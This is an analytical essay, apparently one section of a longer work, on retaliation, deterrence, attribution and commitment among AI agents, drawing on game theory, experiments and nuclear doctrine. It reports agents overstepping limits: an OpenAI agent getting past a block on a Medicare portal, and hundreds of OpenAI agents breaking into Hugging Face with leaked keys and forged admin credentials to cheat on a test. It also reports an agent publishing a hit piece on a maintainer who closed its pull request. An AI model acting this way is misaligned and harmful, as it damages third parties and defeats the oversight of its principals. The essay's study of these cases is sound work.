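On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on medical spending got around a block on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August while reviewing earlier agent activity. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, by emailing a public inbox, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on press reports and OpenAI's own account. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports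 that the prime minister wanted to know why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

This was a detection failure, and in the model a defender never retaliates when everything looks normal. The extent of the intrusion was also uncertain. The prime minister warned that three other health-related sites might have been affected, but BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that officials described the agent's access to three other sites as authorised.

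Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, noticed when agents broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack run entirely by autonomous agents. The company had more than 17,000 recorded events to study, some of them decoys, but it didn't know which model the agents used. It was like the defender with one uninformative alarm, but had far more suspects.

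OpenAI didn't know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected its own data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the two companies made the connection three days later. After an alert about its own agents, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that the agents had been using for storage. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

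Some details changed even after that. On 30 July, Hugging Face corrected its account to make clear that the maintainers of ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test the agents had been taking, had no part in OpenAI's use of it (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). In August, an independent review found that roughly 700 agents had taken part, up from one or two in earlier accounts, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The motive is clearer. Hugging Face concluded that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test (quoted in Schneier, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

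An agent bound to retaliate at once on Hugging Face's behalf would probably have traced the attack only to the nearest account and hit another victim. OpenAI's agents, which carried out the attack, had used passwords and keys that other people had accidentally exposed online, and had launched part of it from an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal.

The model assumes that an attacker at least knows what it has done. In both cases here, the principal learned of its agents' attacks days or months later and then told the victim. A threat of harsh punishment could discourage such disclosure. Suppose a principal that keeps quiet has a 20% chance of exposure and would then lose 10, an expected loss of 2. It will confess only if it would lose less than 2 by doing so. Hugging Face's chief executive was conciliatory once OpenAI had come forward, telling reporters that "we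 strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record. But if confessing always limited the loss to 2, a principal that gained 6 from a deliberate attack would attack and then confess. Victims would have to limit leniency to accidents, and they may find an agent's motives harder to establish than its identity.

### Would identifiers help?

One proposed remedy is to give AI agents something like a licence plate. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues suggested that each running instance of an AI system have an identifier that others could use to look up information about it. In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed extending existing login standards so that an agent could prove who had given it authority and for what. Much of this is still at an early stage, and Schroeder de Witt remarks in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*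 (2025) that work on agent infrastructure often stops short of detailed technical implementation.

An agent planning an attack will leave off its identifier if it can, but identifiers could still help clear innocent agents. If eight of ten equally suspect agents could prove from reliable logs that they were elsewhere, the probability of guilt for each of the other two would rise from 10% to 50%. Services could also refuse agents without an identifier, a form of denial that doesn't depend on catching anyone.

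The Hugging Face case shows how such a scheme might fail. A digital signature proves only that the sender had the right key, and OpenAI's agents were good at obtaining other people's keys. They found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them on a message board they had improvised. Inside OpenAI's network, they extracted a signing key and forged administrator credentials that the system accepted. The false-flag result suggests a forgeable identifier could be worse than none, because victims would trust it and attackers would seek out the agents with the clearest identities.

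An identifier also has to identify the right target. Many of OpenAI's test environments shared one credential for the software server on which the agents built their message board, so the credential alone couldn't show which agent had done what. That may not matter much if the victim retaliates against the principal, but a victim that wanted to cut off one misbehaving agent and keep dealing with the other 699 would need an identifier for each agent. The snippet example adds another complication, since a victim that came to rely on identifiers might become more hesitant to retaliate for attacks that carried none.

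A comparison of two companies' records exposed OpenAI's agents. That suggests rules on what principals must log, how long they must keep the logs and how quickly they must answer a victim's questions. Such rules could work even when an agent hides its identity, but they would depend on the honesty of the principal, who has the most to lose from an accurate answer.

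## What changes when retaliation costs the agent little or nothing?

A defender that loses something by punishing the wrong party has a reason to check the evidence first. Many AI agents may lack that reason because they lose almost nothing by doing harm. The threat in the two-step game failed only because carrying it out left the defender 3 worse off, so removing that loss should help deterrence. But it would also remove a reason for the defender not to strike innocent rivals or threaten harm just to get something out of them.

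### Where the cost comes from

The 3 in the running example stands for several losses added together, and they don't all shrink for software.

Retaliation can use up money, computing time or weapons. An AI agent uses almost nothing when it blocks an account, but it gives up a great deal when it exploits a secret software flaw, which may not work again. An agent on a fixed budget also gives up whatever else it could have done with the time.

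The harm a nuclear state would suffer in return is by far the largest part of what it would lose by retaliating. Ordinary people also worry about being hit back. *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016) studied real encounters between strangers and found that people punished serious violations no more than minor ones. They were more worried that the violator would hit back when the violation was more serious. That can't be the whole explanation, because they didn't punish serious violations more even when they could do it indirectly, by withholding help. An agent that has many copies, or doesn't mind losing its only one, may have little to fear for itself, but a rival could attack its principal's servers or customers instead.

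Retaliation can also end a useful relationship, as when a shop bans a thief and loses a customer. An agent whose principal will delete it after the current task has no future dealings to lose, and one that can open an account under a new name can leave its record behind. Reliable identifiers would put more of an agent's future dealings at risk when it retaliates, because other agents could look up who had struck whom and avoid those that struck too readily.

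People are also reluctant to hurt certain others. *Strengths of social ties modulate brain computations for third-party punishment* reports an experiment in which participants could punish someone who had divided money unfairly. They punished more harshly when it was free (8.32 on average, against 6.15 when they had to pay), but less harshly when they felt close to the person. Training may give an agent a similar reluctance, such as a habit of refusing to damage other people's systems, but it doesn't have to. Emotion can also motivate retaliation. Baliga and colleagues include a "taste for vengeance" among the possible benefits of striking back, so an agent without emotions could lack this reason to retaliate as well as the reluctance to do so.

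The rest of the cost falls on the principal, who may face a lawsuit, an angry business partner or bad publicity. These losses are as large as ever, but the agent may give them little or no weight. Suppose it treats a loss of 20 to its principal as a loss of only 0.1. It will then retaliate whenever this has more than a 1% chance of saving a holding worth 10. If the chance is just above 1%, the principal loses 20 for an expected benefit of about 0.1.

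A case from February 2026 shows how low all these costs can be. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib, closed a pull request (a proposed change to the code) from an account named crabby-rathbun. According to Willison (2026), the proposal was clearly AI-generated, and the account's agent, which ran on software called OpenClaw, replied with a link to a blog post it had written criticising Shambaugh. The post accused him of gatekeeping and complained that he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors", as quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. The harm then spread in a way the agent had not arranged. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that Ars Technica covered the story with quotations he had never given, and later admitted that AI had fabricated them.

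Writing the post took the agent almost no effort, and Shambaugh had no obvious way to retaliate against it. The agent's operator was hardly more exposed. According to a later post by Shambaugh, copied on Longterm Wiki, the operator came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment. The agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine, which protected the operator's personal data. The operator left it running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

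The agent punished somebody who had done nothing to deserve it, since closing a pull request is not an attack. Outsiders can't be certain how much of this the agent decided for itself. 404 Media calls it an "alleged" AI agent and adds that Moltbook, a social network for such agents, contained a great deal of human activity passed off as AI behaviour.

### Three, zero and minus one

The defender in the two-step game has already lost a holding worth 10 when it decides whether to retaliate. The table shows its final payoff if retaliation costs it 3, costs it nothing, or gains it 1 (a cost of −1).

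| Cost of retaliation | Result of doing nothing | Result of retaliating | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −10 | −13 | Do nothing |
| 0 | −10 | −10 | Neither |
| −1 | −10 | −9 | Retaliate |

If retaliating lowers the defender's payoff by 3, the defender won't carry out its threat, and a rival that can work this out attacks. If retaliating raises the defender's payoff by 1, the defender will certainly retaliate, so the rival expects to gain 6 and lose 10 by attacking, and holds back. Each case has only one subgame perfect equilibrium.

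When retaliation costs nothing, the defender does equally well whether it always retaliates, never does, or does so some of the time. Many equilibria therefore pass Selten's test, including "hold back" with "always retaliate" and "attack" with "never retaliate". Carrying out the threat no longer hurts the defender, but the defender still has no reason to do it.

Retaliation is unlikely to cost the agent exactly zero, so a very small cost or gain will usually decide whether it retaliates. A cost of 0.01, perhaps for the electricity behind a network request, makes the threat as empty as a cost of 3 does, while a gain of 0.01 makes retaliation certain. The agent's behaviour could then depend on details that nobody chose with deterrence in mind, such as a stray phrase in its instructions.

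A low cost of retaliation helps an agent that wants a reputation for toughness. In Kreps and Wilson's model, an ordinary defender retaliates to protect its reputation only if it gives each next encounter enough weight relative to the present one. Lowering the cost from 3 to 0.1 cuts that minimum weight from 23% to about 1%, so even an agent with very little interest in the future would retaliate. The cost doesn't directly change how many holdings a reputation protects, but rivals might think an agent more likely to be tough when its cost is low, because at a cost of 0.1 even a very slight taste for retaliation is enough to make it tough.

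People don't follow this theory closely. Bayer (2019) compared versions of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting although both would do better if both cooperated. Being able to punish a partner increased cooperation, but by no more when punishing was an equilibrium choice than when it wasn't. Bayer attributes the revenge that often followed more to emotion than to strategy, and emotion could also have made the original threats believable. An AI agent might lack that motive, or might have learned something like it from human writing.

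### What people do when punishment gets cheaper

Nikiforakis and Normann (2005) varied the price of punishment in *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*. They put 120 people into groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds. In each round, everyone received 20 units and chose how many to put into a common fund. Each unit in the fund paid 0.4 to every member, so contributing a unit raised the group's total earnings but left the contributor 0.6 worse off. Members then saw what the others had put in and could spend units on punishing them. Each unit spent on punishment took one, two, three or four units from its target, depending on the version of the experiment.

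| Harm per unit spent | Average contribution | Average payoff per round | Units spent on punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment possible | 4.69 | 22.81 | – |
| 1 | 8.05 | 22.33 | 300 |
| 2 | 11.83 | 23.90 | 256 |
| 3 | 15.87 | 26.15 | 202 |
| 4 | 17.03 | 28.09 | 102 |

The running example, in which an agent gives up 3 to do 10 of harm, would fall between the last two rows. Backward induction predicts no punishment and no contributions in any version. This prediction came closest when punishment was impossible, with 79% of people contributing nothing in the last two rounds. In the version with the most effective punishment, 75% contributed everything.

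As each unit spent on punishment did more harm, total harm rose from 300 units in the weakest version to 606 at three units of harm per unit spent, then fell to 408 at four. It fell because fewer people gave the others a reason to punish them, which is how a deterrent should work.

*The economics of altruistic punishment and the maintenance of cooperation* (Egas and Riedl, 2008) varied the price and impact of punishment separately. Punishing cost either 1 or 3 and took either 1 or 3 from the target, and a control group couldn't punish at all. Cooperation lasted only when punishment was cheap for the punisher and hurt the target a lot. But groups also earned the least in that version, because punishment destroyed more than the extra cooperation produced. Nikiforakis and Normann's groups did better, but only after an expensive start. Their total earnings overtook those of groups without punishment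 in the fourth round when each unit spent on punishment took four from the target, and in the seventh when it took three.

The cost of punishing may also affect how cooperation spreads. *Low-cost, high-impact altruistic punishment promotes cooperation cascades in human social networks* compares five versions of a similar experiment and finds that the terms of punishment change how far and for how long one person's contributions influence other people's.

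None of these results shows what happens when agents can attack one another with little loss to themselves. In Nikiforakis and Normann's experiment, even the cheapest punishment cost something. Everyone saw exactly what the others had contributed, so nobody had to guess who had given little. The software also gave players new ID numbers every round and didn't reveal who had punished whom, so the targets couldn't take revenge.

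In *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), people learned after each round of punishment who had punished them and could pay to punish those people back. In the sessions that reshuffled the groups every round, players punished 136 times out of a possible 1,080, and the targets retaliated in a quarter of those cases. More than half of the retaliations matched the original punishment, and 13% exceeded it. Contributions averaged 3.77 out of 20, hardly more than the 3.59 that the same people contributed when nobody could punish. In a separate session where targets could not retaliate, punishment raised contributions from 6.9 to 10.4. The published article, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (2008), reports that cooperative players became less willing to punish free riders, so cooperation broke down and groups earned less than they did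 without any punishment.

If AI agents can all strike using few resources, a strike is more likely to meet a reply. An agent that uses few resources to retaliate may therefore still lose a lot when another agent strikes back.

Andrighetto et al. are more optimistic. When players kept the same identifiers throughout, they did not find that the chance to punish back lowered cooperation, and groups contributed and earned more whenever they could communicate. They judged the effect of revenge by comparing their results with earlier experiments, which is weaker evidence than a direct test. Still, AI agents can usually send each other messages, and could use them to explain a punishment or apologise for a mistaken one.

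### No reason to spare the innocent

Baliga and colleagues' attribution model makes the defender worse off whenever it strikes an innocent party, and rules out retaliation when everything looks normal. What follows is an extension of the model that drops both assumptions. Suppose the defender gains slightly by striking a rival, whether or not the rival has attacked. It will then strike after every signal, including the signal that nothing happened. With the chance of retaliation equal to 1 throughout, the rival's cutoff is simply the total probability of all the signals after an attack minus their total probability when nobody attacks. Each total is 1, because some signal always appears. The cutoff is therefore

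1 − 1 = 0

Any rival with anything to gain will attack. In the running example, it ends at −4 if it attacks and −10 if it behaves.

A defender that neither gains nor loses by striking might strike after every signal, after none, or only after convincing evidence. Its payoffs give it no reason to prefer the last of these policies.

The same problem arises when an agent gains from retaliating. The gain supports deterrence only if the agent could not get it without first being attacked, as when retaliation recovers a stolen holding or stops an intrusion in progress. An agent that retaliates by taking over a rival's customers would profit just as much from taking the customers of a rival that had not attacked it.

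One advantage of being able to hit innocent parties without losing anything is that it can strengthen deterrence. In the earlier case of two equally suspect rivals and one alarm, both attacked because each expected to lose only 5. If the defender hits both whenever the alarm sounds, each would lose the full 10 by attacking, so neither attacks.

This kind of collective punishment stops working when one rival attacks regardless of the punishment. Suppose a third rival, which nothing can deter, sets off the alarm on half of all days, and the defender strikes everyone whenever it sounds. A rival that never attacks is then struck on half of all days. Attacking raises its chance of being struck from 50% to 100%. This adds 5 to its expected loss, but it gains 6 from the attack, so it attacks too.

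Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, tested what people do when punishing others pays. One player received $20 and either kept it all or split it equally with a second player. A third player could then take $5 or $10 from the first, whatever the first had done, and in some versions earned a bonus for doing so. In a repeated version with 668 participants, a bonus of only five cents raised the share of selfish decisions that were punished from 51% to 72%, and the share of fair decisions that were punished from 8% to 23%.

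People shared less when punishers were paid, starting in the first round, before any paid punisher had taken any of their money. By the condition *p* − *r*, the bonus should have slightly increased sharing, because keeping the money raised the risk of punishment by 49 percentage points with paid punishers and by 43 with unpaid ones. In another version, with 994 participants, the computer always punished selfish decisions and never fair ones. Sharing increased over eight rounds whether or not players believed that the punisher was earning a bonus, but the gap between the two groups did not close.

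Agents that only calculate their payoffs might not react like this. The largest penalty was $10 and a player gained $10 by keeping everything, so punishment could never have deterred someone who cared only about money. The players who shared must have had other reasons as well, and Alam and Rai think the bonus undermined those reasons by making everyone seem to be after profit. People also expected a paid punisher to punish them even if they shared. An AI agent could expect the same if it knew its opponent profited from every strike.

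A rule limiting whom the punisher could target worked better than a good record. When Alam and Rai told players that the punisher could take money only from those who had kept everything, sharing increased, and it increased more with paid punishers. The equivalent for an AI agent would be permission to retaliate only after an independent check has confirmed an attack, provided its rivals can verify the restriction.

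Principals may choose a paid punisher even when they would earn more without one. Alam and Rai asked 399 people to choose the arrangement that would earn them the most as the second player. Of these, 42.5% chose a paid punisher, 24.5% chose an unpaid one, and 33% chose none. A paid punisher who could take $10 would have left them with $4.73 on average, compared with $5.84 with no punisher. A company that picks the security agent most eager to retaliate could be making the same mistake.

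### Ninety chances of a false alarm

Even an agent that strikes only after an alarm can cause trouble if many others do the same. Ten agents that each watch the other nine make 90 watches in all. If each watch has a 0.1% chance of producing a false alarm on any given day, independently of the others, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999^90 = 8.6%

That amounts to a false alarm about every eleven days. A hundred agents would make 9,900 watches and produce about ten false alarms a day, even with the same error rate for each watch. That rate might look excellent in a test of a single agent.

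A defender that would lose a lot by retaliating has a reason to wait and find out whether an alarm was real. If it would lose nothing, waiting may seem to have only disadvantages, since a real attack could be getting worse in the meantime. But if it retaliates at once and the alarm was false, an innocent agent sees an unprovoked strike and has to decide whether to reply.

If every strike provokes a reply with the same probability *k*, a false alarm leads to an average of 1/(1 − *k*) strikes. The average is about 1.3 at the 25% reply rate that Nikiforakis observed, and 10 at a rate of 90%. If agents always reply, the exchange continues until something external stops it. People usually run out of money or patience, but two programs that lose little by striking could exchange thousands of strikes before either principal noticed.

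### Cheap harm makes extortion easier

Extortion means demanding a concession by threatening harm that the threatener would otherwise have no reason to inflict. Suppose one agent tells another to hand over 4 units of value or lose 10. If the victim refuses, the extortionist faces the same kind of decision as a defender that has just lost a holding. Carrying out the threat would not undo the refusal, so if it would also lose the extortionist 3, the extortionist has no reason to do it, and a victim that knows this can ignore the threat.

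If the harm is free, that argument no longer protects the victim. The extortionist is indifferent between carrying out the threat and not, so an equilibrium in which the victim pays passes Selten's test. Reducing what an agent loses by carrying out a threat makes extortion believable in the same way it makes a defender's retaliation believable. The victim does better by paying if it thinks the chance of harm is above 40%, assuming that payment would keep it safe. If the demand were 1 instead of 4, a 10% chance would be enough. An extortionist that can send messages for almost nothing could therefore make many small demands, even if its victims doubt that it would carry out its threats.

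The assumption about payment is a weak point in the scheme. Harming the victim still costs the extortionist nothing after the victim has paid, so the extortionist can demand another 4 the next day. If it gains 1 by doing harm, it will do the harm whether or not the victim pays. The victim then ends at −14 if it pays and −10 if it refuses, so it should refuse. The most effective extortionist would have some reason to harm those who refuse and another to spare those who pay, such as a reputation for keeping its word.

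Deterrence, like extortion, requires assuring the target that it won't be punished if it complies. But a rival that gives in to a deterrent threat keeps everything it already had, while a victim of extortion has to give something up and may show other extortionists that it will give in.

### Retaliation that proves little

Threats that require little sacrifice also don't show how determined the threatener is. In a 1997 article, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A government can sink costs, for instance by moving troops, which it has to pay for whatever happens next. Or it can tie its hands, for instance by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. Either can persuade an opponent, because a bluffing government might be unwilling to do it.

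Suppose a rival thinks that 30% of defenders would retaliate. If a threatening message is free, bluffers will send one too, so the rival will still believe 30% after reading it. Deterrence in the running example requires 60%. If sending a warning means giving up more than any bluffer would, but less than serious defenders would, only serious defenders will send it, and the belief of a rival that receives it will rise to 100%.

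Actual retaliation can be just as uninformative. Suppose an agent has blocked 50 intruders without spending money or risking a counterattack. This shows that it blocks intruders, which should influence a rival that would suffer from being blocked. But it is poor evidence that the agent would do either in response to something worse, because an agent unwilling to spend money or risk a counterattack would have blocked the same 50 intruders.

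An agent could try to prove more by retaliating at a loss, such as by cancelling a profitable contract with the attacker, but its principal would bear that loss. If rivals know that the agent ignores its principal's losses, they would learn no more from the cancelled contract than from a blocked account.

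## Can agents bind themselves to retaliate, and is it wise to?

An agent that can't prove its resolve by spending its own resources could instead try to give up the choice of whether to retaliate. The defender in the two-step game fails to deter because it decides again after the attack, when retaliating would only add a loss of 3. A machine that retaliates automatically and that nobody can switch off would remove that decision, and a rival that knows about the machine would expect retaliation.

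Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, imagined an extreme version of this idea in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). His "doomsday machine", buried deep underground and connected through a computer to hundreds of sensors, would destroy all human life if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. Such a machine would be frightening, certain to act and fairly cheap. Kahn rejected it mainly because nobody could control it. Suppose that retaliation reduces the defender's payoff in the running example by 1,000 instead of 3. A machine that deters every attack would save a holding worth 10, but a 1% chance of a false trigger would bring an expected loss of 10.

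The Soviet Union built a partial version, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, that left the last step to people. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a system that, once switched on, used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a junior official in a bunker. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019), three officers there would then fire small rockets that flew across the country and launched the remaining missiles.

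A retaliation system can deter only rivals who know about it, but it may also help its owner avoid mistakes. The Soviet Union kept its retaliation system, Perimeter, secret, and Western analysts learned of it only in the 1990s. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on Perimeter, later said that it also guarded against Soviet mistakes. Leaders who received a doubtful warning could wait, because retaliation would follow if the attack turned out to be real. An AI agent with a reliable automatic reply could likewise take time to check the evidence.

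Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an American equivalent in 2019. Tom Nichols, of the US Naval War College, criticised the idea harshly, largely because taking people out of the decision could start a nuclear war by accident.

### Do people believe an automated threat?

In September 2023, Schwartz and Horowitz asked 800 British citizens to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. Some participants read that Putin would make the final decision, and others that a computer would launch automatically. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

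A second study, with about 1,060 people, left out the sentences about who would make the final decision, since a real system might include an override. In the third, 117 members of the British parliament each read both versions in random order. The table shows what changed when the threat was automated.

| Participants | Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Support for crossing the line | Estimated chance of a mistaken launch |
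|---|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens | 12 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 citizens | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
| 117 members of parliament | No clear difference (about 39% either way) | 9 points lower | No clear difference |

In the first study, 20% of participants strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when Putin would decide. A 12-point rise in a rival's estimate of the chance of retaliation is useful but modest. In the running example, it would stop only a rival that already put that chance between 48% and 60%.

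The fear of mistakes makes even that doubtful. Deterrence depends on *p* − *r*, the chance of punishment after an attack minus the chance of punishment without one. In the first study, both estimates rose by about the same amount with automation, so if the answers are comparable, automation barely changed the difference. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might itself persuade a target to back down. For a target that only weighs expected outcomes, that fear is a reason to back down only if doing so would get the machine switched off.

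The politicians' answers are harder to explain, because automation made them more cautious without making them think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain of their estimates, or thought a retreat would be easier to justify to voters if a computer was in charge. Neither explanation would reliably apply to an AI agent facing an automated threat.

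In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call automated launch incredibly dangerous and say that their results don't mean states should adopt it. A machine that makes threats believable is just as useful to an aggressor as to a defender. They point out that Perimeter was meant for defence, whereas the Russia in their scenario uses automation to keep territory it has just seized.

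### Can you intend to do something pointless?

A defender without such a machine has to rely on its own intention to retaliate. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent can have that intention when it knows that retaliation would achieve nothing. The puzzle comes from four premises that each look reasonable:

1. A genuine intention to retaliate is the best way to prevent a terrible attack, and a bluff would fail.
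2. It is rational to do whatever best serves one's aims.
3. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would serve none of those aims.
4. It is irrational to intend something that one knows it would be irrational to do.

The first two premises imply that the defender should form the intention, and the other two imply that it shouldn't.

In the moral version, from Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), a defender can probably prevent a vast and unjust harm only by intending to hurt innocent people in return. The intention would very likely work, and the threatened harm is no greater than the harm it would prevent, but carrying out the threat would be wrong. Kavka concludes that it would be right to form the intention, so it can't always be wrong to intend a wrong act. We usually judge an intention by the act it leads to, because the act is its only important effect. But an intention to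 retaliate also affects what other people do, and if it deters them, the defender never has occasion to retaliate.

Kavka then argues that a rational and good person could not form this intention. Someone who ignored the conclusive reasons against retaliating would not be good, and someone who accepted those reasons but was still disposed to retaliate would not be rational. A solemn vow wouldn't help, because a rational intention has to rest on reasons for the act itself. He describes such a person as "a captive in the prison of his own virtue", who could escape only by becoming less rational or less good.

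Kavka expected few real cases, because bluffing usually has a reasonable chance of success. Bluffing is much less likely to work when rivals can read an agent's code or test its model in private, so such cases could be fairly common among AI agents.

The philosopher David Gauthier (1984) denied that retaliating would be irrational. In the running example, suppose that rivals can tell what the defender intends. If it doesn't intend to retaliate, a rival always attacks, and the defender ends at −10. If it does intend to retaliate, a rival attacks only one time in ten, and the defender ends at −13 when that happens. Its average result is then −1.3, far better than −10. Gauthier argued that the defender accounted for the risk of being attacked when it adopted the policy, so it can't accept the policy and reject the act that the policy requires. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, took a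 similar view of the moral question, arguing that if the threat is legitimate, carrying it out needs no separate justification.

David Lewis, in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), replied that Gauthier was treating two choices as one: "To form an intention today is one thing. To retaliate tomorrow is something else." Before the attack, the defender compares −1.3 with −10 and should form the intention. After the attack, it compares −13 with −10 and should do nothing if it still can. Lewis saw no contradiction in this, though he thought it sad that forming the intention, which was right, might cause the defender to retaliate wrongly later.

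Gauthier later changed his mind about threats. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he tests a plan by asking whether someone who carries it out ends up better off than if they had never adopted it. Keeping a promise to a partner who has already helped can pass this test, but carrying out a failed threat does not, because the defender ends at −13 and would have had −10 without the threat. I think Gauthier concedes most of Lewis's point here. The defender also still cannot deter a rival that knows it reasons this way, because the rival will not believe the threat.

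### Leaving the decision to the designer

An engineer doesn't have to intend to retaliate in order to build an agent that will. Lewis lists automatic retaliation among the ways to deter an attack without raising the paradox. But the engineer still has to decide whether it is right to build something that would do wrong if the threat failed to prevent an attack.

Kavka's argument would permit this only when there is at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil, and that condition gets harder to meet as an agent runs more copies. A 0.1% chance per year that one copy retaliates against an innocent party may seem acceptable, but with 1,000 copies that fail independently, the chance that at least one does so within the year is 63%.

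The engineer also has to decide whether to include an off switch. If the principal can stop the retaliation, it still faces the choice between −10 and −13 after an attack. If a rival thinks the principal is as likely as not to use the switch, it puts the probability of retaliation at 50% and attacks. Removing the switch restores the threat, but then nobody can stop retaliation triggered by a false alarm.

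Training a disposition into an agent is less exact than writing a rule. Lewis considers the objection that giving someone a real intention to retaliate means giving them a desire to do it, which would make retaliation rational for them. He answers that it would be rational only in a minimal sense if the new desire clashed with all their others. An AI agent trained to value retaliation, but otherwise trained to serve its principal, would have this conflict. It might reason its way out of retaliating, or retaliate in cases the designer never considered.

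### Agents that read each other's code

Commitments work only if rivals believe them, and software can sometimes offer the best possible evidence by showing its code. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's code before acting. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that program equilibria include every ordinary pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, because a player can always submit a program that ignores the opponent's code and takes a fixed action.

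Suppose two agents each have one holding, and decide at the same moment whether to attack the other's. As before, an attacker gains 6 and its victim loses 10. If both hold back, each gets 0, and if both attack, each gets −4. Without access to each other's code, both attack, because attacking leaves an agent 6 better off whatever the other does. Now let each submit this program:

```
if the other program's text is identical to mine:
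    hold back
otherwise:
    attack
```

Two copies hold back and get 0 each. A player that submits anything else will be attacked, so the best it can get is −4. Neither has a reason to change its program, and they have a peaceful equilibrium in a game that lasts one round. The threat is believable because the punishment is already in the code, and no one decides again after an attack. (A program can work out its own text even if nobody supplies it, as *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) explains.)

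The weakness is that the program attacks any program whose text differs from its own. If two peaceful companies wrote versions that differed by one comma, their agents would attack each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes programs that respond to another program's behaviour instead of its text. One type holds back if it can prove that the other program will hold back against it, and two programs of this type can each find that proof.

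Another type of program simulates its opponent. With a small probability, such as 5%, it holds back without running a simulation. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program against itself and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one program holds back under the 5% rule, which takes about 19 simulations on average. An opponent that always attacks faces a 95% chance of retaliation, well above the 60% threshold.

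With a third agent, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, because there are two opponents to simulate, and the number of simulations can grow without end. Programs that share a source of random numbers can avoid this by all stopping at the same level, but rivals would have to agree to share that source.

### Many bargains, including bad ones

The same device can enforce a very unequal arrangement. Suppose A's program attacks B 35% of the time and B's program never attacks, as long as each finds the exact text it expects in the other. If either finds anything else, it attacks. A gets 2.1 on average and B gets −3.5, but B has no reason to switch, because any other program would bring it −4 at best. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states the general result that programs able to read each other can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player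 at least what it could guarantee itself, so readable code makes threats believable but doesn't determine which player benefits from them.

Such programs are also hard to predict. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) finds that even the outcomes of single games are often counterintuitive and poorly understood. Language models add to the difficulty because their behaviour depends on billions of weights that nobody can read like a program. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* avoids this problem by using language models as approximate interpreters of the other player's code. An approximate reading is more practical than a proof, but it might miss a hidden exception.

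Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write programs for these games and revise them over repeated play. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative, some simply maximised payoffs, and some were deceptive. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner are hopeful that such games can help researchers steer models towards cooperation. But deceptive programs emerged even though every player could see the code, so a rival that can read a commitment may still misunderstand it.

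### Racing to commit first

Agents that can make firm commitments may be tempted to make them too soon. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether their present options result from someone's earlier bad behaviour. Such an agent gives in to a bully that has already committed, since resisting would only make things worse. Each agent therefore wants to commit first.

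Suppose two agents are dividing a contract worth 10. If neither commits, they take 5 each. If one commits to fighting unless it gets 8, the other accepts 2. If both commit before seeing the other's choice, they fight and each loses 5. In the equilibrium where both use the same policy, each commits 30% of the time, so they fight in 9% of encounters. Each gets 4.1 on average, less than the 5 it would get if neither could commit. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so if every pair had a contract to divide, about four fights would break out on average.

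A person in this position might back down at the last moment, but a program that can't change course will go through with the clash. Thinking more carefully before committing would help, though a rival that doesn't stop to think may commit first.

The post begins with a note that its claims are strong, vague and weakly held, and its argument is conceptual and untested by experiment. Critics doubt that highly capable agents would let whoever moved first take nearly everything, since committing against an agent known to resist bullies leads only to fights. Kokotajlo has accepted that agents worthy of the word "rational" would probably cope, but he isn't confident that the systems people build will be rational in that sense.

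### Refusing to give in

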